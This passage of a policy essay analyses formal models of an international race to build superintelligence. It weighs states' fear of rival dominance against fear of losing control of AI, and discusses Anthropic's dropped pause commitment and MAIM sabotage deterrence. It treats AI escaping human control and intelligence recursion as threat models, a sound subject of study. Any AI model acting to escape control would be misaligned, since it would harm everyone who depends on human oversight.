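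With lost control scored at 0, a state will hold back while its rival races only if joining the race would add a great deal of danger. If a lone race carries a 50 per cent risk of lost control, the risk of a joint race must exceed 91 per cent. Even then, the rival may still race. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in a lone race and 90 per cent in a joint race. Racing alone is worth 80, mutual restraint 60, holding back alone 8 and a joint race 5.5. This is a game of chicken, in which each state wants to race if the other will hold back and to hold back if the other will race. The government that seems less afraid of losing control has the advantage, so each has a reason to hide its fear.

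As long as a lone race is as dangerous as a joint one, a worse disaster lowers the payoffs for joining in and staying out by the same amount. If the state's own entry adds to the risk, a worse disaster lowers the payoff for joining in by more. Suppose a lone race carries a 50 per cent risk of lost control and a joint race 60 per cent. If the payoff for lost control is below −170, the state does better to stay out even when it is certain that the rival will race, so mutual racing is no longer a stable outcome. At −200, for example, joining in is worth −98 and staying out −95.

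### Three models of the race

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is the simplest of the three published models most directly concerned with states. It assumes that states put survival first, so any non-negligible chance of war, lost control or upheaval at home makes both the United States and China prefer that nobody build. Such a small risk is enough partly because a state that wants only to survive gains nothing from ruling others that it did not already have under mutual restraint.

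Their printed payoff table does not fit this argument. It gives each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but it gives a lone cooperator 2 and a lone defector 0. A state would then do better to cooperate even against a defector (2 rather than 1), and there would be no dilemma. But they write that if one player defects, the other should defect too. The last two entries seem to be swapped. If a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 2, the table does describe a trust dilemma, and a state should cooperate if it puts the chance that its rival will cooperate at one-ninth (about 11 per cent) or more.

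That low figure is consistent with Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that verification could be far from perfect and still work. They argue that the confidence a state needs falls as the gap in payoff between mutual restraint and a joint race widens. This holds if the gap widens because racing has become more likely to end in lost control, but it may not hold if the gap widens because the state fears foreign rule more. For the government that believes "Better dead than Red", the gap grows from 32.5 to 47.5, yet the confidence it needs rises.

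*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) leaves open which game the countries are playing. Each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

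Accelerating against a cautious rival improves a country's prospects by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this exceeds *c*, and in a coordination game, here the same as a trust dilemma, if it is less than *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 10 and *x* is 0.2, the improvement is 0.3 × 90, or 27. Two cautious countries expect 55 each, while a country that accelerates alone expects 82 − *c*. It will accelerate if *c* is 20, because it then expects 62, but not if *c* is 40, because it then expects 42.

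A country stays cautious only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The minimum confidence it needs is the gain from accelerating divided by the resulting loss, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. When *c* is 40, this is 27/40, or about 68 per cent, and doubling *c* halves it. Fear of a rival's victory lowers *B*, so the country needs more confidence. Fear of a shared catastrophe increases *c*, so it needs less. But however large *c* is, caution is never the best reply to acceleration, because the country bears the loss once its rival has accelerated, whatever it does itself. It then expects 55 − *c* if it accelerates too and only 28 − *c* if it does not.

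In this model, somebody always gets AGI, even if both countries are cautious. An agreement on mutual caution would satisfy the adviser, because the resulting AI would be safer, but each country would still have a 50 per cent chance of coming second, which is the outcome the minister most fears. Showing that countries can cooperate on safety in such a model therefore does not necessarily show that they can ban superintelligence.

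Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, in which each country chooses a pace and keeps to it, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each round. Until it arrives, each country earns returns from ordinary AI progress, which may be higher under caution. In the example with a cost of 20, accelerating alone is worth 7 more than caution when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, caution is the better choice as long as its interim return is at least 0.8 higher each round. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 7. The sooner AGI seems likely to arrive, the less these interim returns can help sustain an agreement. Each country can also threaten to accelerate for ever if the other does so once. This threat can support caution if AGI is distant enough, joint caution earns more in the meantime than joint acceleration, and each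 side can detect cheating.

Root (2026), a second RAND author, is more pessimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with the United States and China in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring them the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation on non-proliferation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

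Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, but it worsens the competition in Root's. This may be because countries in the first model choose how fast to develop, while those in Root's can sabotage each other. A country can slow down next year after developing too fast this year, but it may never catch up if sabotage destroys its data centres. In all three models, cooperation becomes possible, or easier, when the governments all have more to fear from the technology itself.

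The models differ on what a government without that fear would do. In Katzke and Futerman's model, states would still prefer restraint because of the dangers of war and domestic tyranny. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, *c* can include war, so great-power conflict alone could make restraint stable if it were harmful enough. Root treats the prospect of attack as a further source of instability that intensifies the rivalry, rather than as a reason to avoid racing.

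### Can fear stop a race that has begun?

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. The expected cost of ruin is therefore the same whether a state goes first or second, so it does not affect the decision. The paper calls this the "cancellation effect". It results in a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The paper finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

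The illustration shows the same effect. With lost control scored at −900 and a 10 per cent chance of it, both states expect −40.5 from a joint race, compared with 60 if both hold back. Each still races if it expects the other to, because holding back alone is worth −81. But the severity of losing control can still matter before a race starts. With the same numbers, a state that expects restraint would hold back, because mutual restraint is worth 60 and racing alone has an expected value of 0. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* draws this distinction when it compares its results with those of Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice countries face before the race begins. A frightening accident might therefore keep two governments out of a race, but fail to stop them if it came after each already assumed the other would accelerate.

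Other models give a different answer because they let a state reduce the danger by restraining itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does win, it causes no catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1. In a winner-takes-all contest, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*.

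For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, the states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where each will pause as long as its rival does. Above about 8.9, each will pause even if its rival races. Fear alone will therefore keep a government out of a race only if it thinks the gap between defeat and catastrophe is at least about nine times the gap between victory and defeat.

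Anything that makes defeat less bad lowers both thresholds. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe victory, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, since a state that is unsure a sprint would succeed has less reason to risk one.

Unequal states can end up in a worse position. Roussel and colleagues describe a "Subversion" world in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, this happens for values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6. Both states fear losing control equally, but only the leader acts on this fear, because it will probably win anyway.

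Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The world is in danger only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

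The model has three ranges of risk. When the danger is low, the firms race. In the middle range, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high, keeping pace with safety research is still an equilibrium, but racing at full speed regardless of the other firm is not, because the leading firm sets the level of danger. If it slows down, the danger falls at once, and when the risk is high enough, that reduction is worth letting the follower narrow the gap.

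In one of their examples from the middle range, a leader faces a rival that never slows down. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout. This small difference is enough to make the leader race. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader would do better to slow down.

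In the basic version of the model, the firms see each other's progress immediately. This removes much of the temptation to cheat, because if one firm speeds up, its rival will soon race too. In the illustration, if a state's rival could detect cheating at once and match it, neither state would race alone. The state would choose between 60 for continued restraint and 55(1 − *p*) for a joint race, so it would keep to the agreement at any *p*, even zero. *p* must exceed 40 per cent only because a state has a chance to race without being matched.

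When Fudenberg and Koh let the firms hide their progress until they deploy it, a cheat can build up a lead before its rival responds. Joint pacing survives in the middle range of risk only if that delay is short enough, but at high risk it survives any delay. Two governments that are very afraid of losing control could therefore keep an agreement while knowing little about each other's laboratories, but moderately fearful governments would need to detect cheating quickly.

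## Whether each fear restrains a state's own project or only its rivals'

A government can stop its own AI project more easily than a rival's, because it knows where the laboratory is and can close it without spies or missiles. Whether it wants to depends on which fear it holds. A government that fears a rival's dominance would see its own project as the remedy, because a state that develops advanced AI first need not submit to anyone. But the same project would seem like one more place where disaster could begin if the government feared losing control of AI.

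The minister would therefore cut off the rival's supply of chips and spend more at home. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, attributes the same priorities to people who want their country to race, who avoid anything that slows its own developers and try to slow everyone else's. The adviser would also like to slow the rival, but would close the home laboratory too unless somebody could show that keeping it open made the world safer.

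The minister's fear can restrain the home project only indirectly. A race may provoke the rival to speed up or attack, and the rival may also steal what the home project builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which only the top level keeps out the best-resourced state attackers, and observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, gets the model without paying for the research. A minister who worried about this might delay a training run until the laboratory was secure, but would then go ahead.

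### Reasons to keep building despite the danger

Many people who fear losing control still want their own side to build superintelligence, some because they trust their own engineers more than the rival's. Suppose a government fears losing control but not foreign rule. It gives its own engineers a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and the rival's engineers a 40 per cent chance. If building first would stop the rival from ever building, this government should go ahead whenever it thinks the rival is more than 25 per cent likely to build, since a quarter of 40 per cent is 10 per cent. The rival may hold the same opinion with the roles reversed. Each will then build to stop the other from building, even though at least one of them is wrong about whose engineers are more careful.

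This reasoning works only if building first stops the rival. If the rival builds a superintelligence anyway, a second one raises the chance that somebody loses control from 40 to 46 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.6, if the two risks are independent). The careful builder therefore needs a system strong enough to prevent all others, which amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. An adviser who accepts the argument therefore asks for what the minister wanted, and a foreign intelligence service would have trouble telling the two apart.

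Honest disagreement about the danger makes this worse. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If ten laboratories each estimate the danger in good faith and nine hold back, the one that goes ahead has probably underestimated it.

A state may also build because it believes its rival will build regardless, so that stopping at home would achieve nothing. Governments have badly misjudged their rivals' weapons programmes before. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount how Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would give up if it thought it was far behind. The US Air Force privately credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of intercontinental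 missiles as early as 1959, but the United States responded by building its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

The most ambitious reason is a plan to win first and use the lead for safety. As Rendall and colleagues recount, Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a "healthy lead" so that it could "cash in" part of it during an intelligence explosion by working more on alignment, which means making an AI's aims match those its makers intend. Washington would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to refrain from a preventive war in the meantime. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government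 with tolerable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest formal model of how much safety a developer gives up when it fears both disaster and defeat. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

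Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1, which is how Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded state sees foreign rule. Enmity therefore measures the fear of rival dominance relative to the fear of losing control. A team that preferred a disaster to a rival's success would have an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

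When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the higher chance of winning adds *εse*/*μ* to its expected payoff. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe if it did, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the teams choose that level, or complete safety if it is above 1.

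With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to zero, although neither team fears a disaster any more than before.

The result depends on what the teams know about one another's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When *μ* is 2, which makes skill count for more, the formulas give the following risks of disaster.

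| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know anyone's capability, because a team that might already be winning has less reason to gamble. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams gamble in this situation and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

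The model gives Aschenbrenner's plan some support, since a leader with a known lead uses it to take precautions. But the lead it needs to be completely safe grows with its fear of its rival, and is twice as large at full enmity as at an enmity of 0.5. A leader whose rival is level with it takes no precautions. No team in the model can stay out of the race, and somebody always builds the AI, so the results show how carefully teams race but cannot show whether they would agree to stop.

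### Luck, secrecy and a rival's accidents

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of two states allows for luck. State 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *d* is how far its capability minus safety exceeds its rival's and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *d* is 0.5, state 1 wins 62 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and more than 99 per cent when *m* is 10. When decisiveness is low, reducing safety barely improves a state's chances, so both states are careful. Under most conditions, a more decisive race is more dangerous.

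An intelligence recursion would probably make a race highly decisive, because a small lead could grow quickly as each system helped build the next. If so, governments would be most tempted to drop precautions just when losing control was most likely.

Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy helps. States that can see each other's capabilities may cut safety drastically if they find that they are close, but if they are far apart, the laggard tends to give up and the leader can relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is riskier than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. In one worked case, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes the riskier option at an *m* of about 6.

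They also consider what happens if the loser's project can cause a disaster too, which seems realistic for AI, since a laboratory in second place can also lose control of a system. Each state's caution slows only its own project, while both states share the benefit. Suppose neither state knows its own capability, enmity is at its maximum and both projects matter equally to overall safety. Each state then takes only half the precautions it would take if only the winner's project affected safety, provided it was not already choosing complete safety.

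A long lead may also provide less safety than those who plan to win first assume. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, according to the same work, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. Even if the leader uses its lead responsibly, a desperate follower could cause a catastrophe that harms the leader too.

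### The case against racing and the best reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is against a country's own interests, even if its government cares about nobody else. For much of the argument, they accept the racers' premises that AGI is feasible soon and would bring a decisive advantage. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, adjust its payoffs in two steps, and then turn to the gains from cooperation.

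| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

One argument against racing is that if it doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI, or use it for safety work, before its successor arrives. Supporters of racing answer that safety research needs advanced systems to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much of this research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer who cannot risk stopping after a bad result.

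Successful alignment would also leave other dangers in place. People in control of an obedient AGI could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war to stop it from being built, and competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to machines. Dealing with these dangers takes laws and treaties, which engineers cannot speed up.

Under the payoffs in the last row, racing is never worse than holding back. A state gets 3 whether it races or not if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would bring further benefits, which would make mutual restraint worth more than racing alone. They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage. Counting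 this would lower the payoff for racing alone, since a state that races alone can also lose control, and the game would become a trust dilemma.

The racers' best reply is that the rival is racing anyway, so most of the danger exists whatever one does, and joining in adds a little to it while greatly reducing the chance of subjugation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any rival is certain to race regardless of what others do, and argue that a country which races makes its rival more likely to do the same. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race.

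A calculation using the payoffs in the last row of the table shows how much this influence matters. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent likely to race if we race, and 30 per cent likely if we hold back. Holding back is then worth 2.1 (0.7 × 3), and racing is worth 1.2 (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1). If the rival is instead 60 per cent likely to race whatever we do, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.8. With these payoffs, restraint is better only if it cuts the chance that the rival races by more than a third. If cooperation brought further benefits, a smaller cut would be enough.

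The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how a foreign government would respond. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race and that American talk of a race could provoke it to start. If they are right, American restraint could have a large effect. But a rival can respond only to restraint it notices and believes, and a secret project would look the same from abroad whether or not it was running.

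### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, also had to weigh the danger of a rival against the danger of a catastrophe they might cause themselves. Edward Teller feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. Its heat might cause nuclei in the air to fuse, and if the fusion released energy faster than the surrounding gas lost it, the reaction would spread. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller privately urged the government to delay development so that the scientists could do more calculations and tests. The project's scientists found that such a reaction was improbable, but Teller and some of his colleagues were still worried when the first bomb was tested, at Trinity, in July 1945.

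Work continued partly because the calculations were reassuring. Even Arthur Compton, who preferred slavery to the risk of ending mankind, stayed with the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give weight to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein had warned Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, but he said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. The scientists sincerely feared a German bomb, but Germany was much further behind than they thought.

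Fear of Germany cannot explain the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The United States was still at war with Japan, and it had a nearly finished weapon on which it had spent 0.4 per cent of its national income in 1944 alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues think caution also declined because confidence grew. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it began to spend heavily on building one.

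This is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem. The physicists could calculate the danger from what they knew about nuclei, and the result was favorable. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence. We also do not know what the project's leaders would have done if the physicists had put the chance of disaster at one in ten.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies provide a more recent test, because some of their leaders say they fear losing control. Anthropic's founders set out to create safe AI. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos that AI progress was too fast and called for regulation to force the industry's leaders to slow down. The company had also promised to restrain itself. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published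 in September 2023, it committed to pause if its models reached a dangerous level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready.

Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. A fearful government could use the same arguments to keep building: it is more careful than the others, they will go ahead anyway, and it can do more for safety by staying in the lead. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it was acting on a forecast of its competitors' behaviour, much as the US Air Force did in 1957.

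Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an announcement on the same day. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. It might also need some safeguards that a single company could not put in place alone, and it cited RAND's judgement that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible". One executive told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

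The new policy still promises delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This is Aschenbrenner's plan on the scale of a company. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good, as a player in a trust dilemma would.

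The old promise had been weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They add that because crossing a threshold could trigger a costly pause, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that it had crossed one. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. But they write that an actual pause would have credibly signalled that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should do more to get the regulation that would solve it.

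Others were harsher. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September, saying the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and other signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They included Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster technological progress, so the signatories cannot all have had the same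 objection.

The share sale raised more than $81 billion. With that much money at stake, a company with no fear of less careful rivals might have acted as Anthropic did, so outsiders cannot tell how far its conduct reflects a sincere fear of them. But the episode does show that professing a fear of losing control does little to guarantee restraint when competitors are close behind. Amodei's appeal in September fits this pattern, since he asked the whole industry to slow down, which no company would have to do alone. A company that wants its competitors to stop can do little except persuade them or lobby for laws, whereas a government can also threaten to wreck a foreign rival's project.

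## How a threat of sabotage works under each fear

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think governments should make such threats to one another, and expect that they will. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that powerful states can already spy on and damage one another's AI projects, and have strong reasons to do so. If those states make clear what would provoke them and how they would respond, they may not have to carry out their threats.

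Proponents of threatening sabotage justify the risk by arguing that a rival's AI project endangers a state whether it succeeds or fails. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation quotes their key claim that a state's survival is threatened if the rival loses control of its AI, and also if the rival keeps control and the AI is powerful. A government that accepts this argument can threaten its rival without deciding which outcome it expects.

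The sabotage would come in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. The lowest steps are covert and affect only the AI project. Higher steps are open and more destructive, and the highest threaten things unrelated to AI. A state that starts near the bottom gives its rival a chance to stop and, as MIRI notes, finds out whether harsher measures are necessary.

The main red line is an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, distinguishes this from the research that people now do with AI's help. Hendrycks's example, which MIRI quotes, is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects a recursion to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

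MAIM's name echoes the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction, under which a nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate afterwards. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which retaliation against an AGI builder comes too late. A leader that builds AGI and keeps control of it dominates its rival in every domain, so the rival cannot strike back. If the leader loses control, the rival is ruined too, and punishing the leader would not undo the damage. MAIM's threat therefore has to work before the system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

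### One threat, two demands

The minister and the adviser could both support this policy, but they would want to threaten the rival over different things. The minister would tolerate a rival that stayed a month ahead, but would draw the red line at one that pulled further ahead every week. The adviser would draw it at letting AI systems design their successors unchecked, even if the project doing so was in last place.

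A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, says that either a large gap in capability or a high perceived risk that the rival will lose control can trigger sabotage. The commenter also says that a state's security depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, not on how capable the rival's AI is. This is true only of the fear of rival dominance. If two states advanced at the same pace, the minister might never be alarmed, however powerful their systems became, but the adviser would grow more worried as the systems became more capable.

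A recursion is a convenient red line because it worries both officials. But even without one, a rival could build a commanding lead with more chips and better human ideas, and an AI could escape from a project that had never automated its research. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article on MAIM, words the threat in the minister's terms, saying that rival leaders would not stand idly by "if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent". The managers of a careless laboratory in third place might reasonably conclude that the threat did not apply to them, since they were not close to a monopoly.

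The minister's threat is aimed at the rival that is ahead or about to be, while the adviser's has to cover anyone who uses the forbidden method. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that if a state began a recursion, even its allies would have reason for grave concern, because they would suffer too if it lost control. By the same reasoning, a government that makes the adviser's threat must also forbid recursion at home, or its rival will assume that safety is a pretext.

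The officials would also disagree about when to withdraw the threat. The defender of MAIM describes stealing a rival's model weights as arguably a form of sabotage, since the theft narrows the gap. The theft might satisfy the minister completely, but the adviser would see that two governments now had a dangerous system. A government facing both demands may therefore not know what would satisfy them. If it slows down to improve its safeguards, it may still be ahead, and if it shares its model, it may spread the danger. Stopping altogether would meet both demands, but that is the largest concession.

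The two officials would disagree even about computer security. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can monitor them and interfere without missiles. This suits the minister if the rival is ahead. The adviser would worry that poorly guarded weights would reach developers who took fewer precautions. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a danger of very good security in *Against racing to AGI*. If projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, states could threaten only missile strikes, and a state might fire on a data centre that it wrongly believed held a secret training run.

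### Seven conditions for deterrence

In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis lists seven conditions that a threat must meet to deter, and concludes that MAIM is unlikely to provide an effective or stable regime. He applies the conditions to MAIM as a whole, while the table below applies them to each fear separately. In the table, "easier" and "harder" compare one fear with the other. The first five rows concern the fear of the government making the threat, and the last two concern the fear of the government receiving it.

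| Condition | Fear of rival dominance | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot do what is feared without crossing the red line | Harder: it can gain a lead without automating its research | Easier: automated research is a large part of the danger, though an AI might escape earlier |
| The threatening state can monitor the line | Harder to get access, because the rival gains by hiding its progress | Harder to interpret, because safeguards matter as well as progress |
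| It can communicate the line clearly | Harder: "too far ahead" changes as both sides advance | Easier: one rule about methods can bind both sides |
| It is able to carry out the threat | Easier: a delay may be enough for it to catch up | Harder: it has to hold back every dangerous project, perhaps for many years |
| It is willing to carry out the threat | Weaker if it hopes to catch up or trusts its nuclear deterrent | Stronger if it is convinced of the danger, but few governments are |
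| The cost to the rival exceeds the gain | Harder: the gain may be lasting security or rule over others | Easier: the likelier a disaster, the less there is to gain |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Harder: a state that dreads subjugation may accept almost any risk | Easier: a frightened government already has a reason to stop |

Monitoring is difficult in both cases. MIRI observes that developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can gain abilities after its initial training. A foreign government has to judge such things through spies. If it fears dominance, it must estimate how fast the gap is growing, which means measuring the progress of two projects, one of them hidden. If it fears losing control, it must judge whether the rival's safeguards will hold. This is probably harder, but the rival has more reason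 to help, because a government that fears an accident in its own laboratory may welcome outsiders who look for mistakes.

MIRI finds a circularity in MAIM. The threat of sabotage is meant to give states leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI concludes that states would have to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, which would be much more provocative. A rival that wanted inspections for its own safety would remove this circularity, and states would not need to make such threats.

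A government's willingness to attack depends partly on whether it sees another way to survive. Delaney notes that China might expect to catch up quickly, or to steal American models, and so see no need for sabotage. China would also have to fear American retaliation. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A government convinced that AI could escape human control has one fewer reason to wait, because catching up would not protect anyone from an AI that nobody controls.

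Few governments seem convinced. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless, though they think it more likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A shared danger may also make each government less willing to attack, because it can hope that another state will do so and suffer the retaliation.

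### How large the penalty has to be

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it, since it ends up without a programme either way. It might as well press on and hope that the sabotage fails.

The illustrative scores used earlier (100 for winning and keeping control, 60 for mutual restraint, 0 for lost control) show when this objection holds. Suppose one state considers racing while its rival holds back and threatens sabotage. With probability *s*, the sabotage works in time and both states return to 60, but the racer also suffers a penalty *c*, which might be wasted money, lost trade or wider damage. If the sabotage fails, the racer's expected score is 100(1 − *p*), where *p* is its own estimate of the chance of losing control. The threat deters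 the racer if *c* is at least (40 − 100*p*)(1 − *s*)/*s*.

| Racer's estimate of the chance of lost control | Penalty needed if sabotage works half the time | Penalty needed if it works a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
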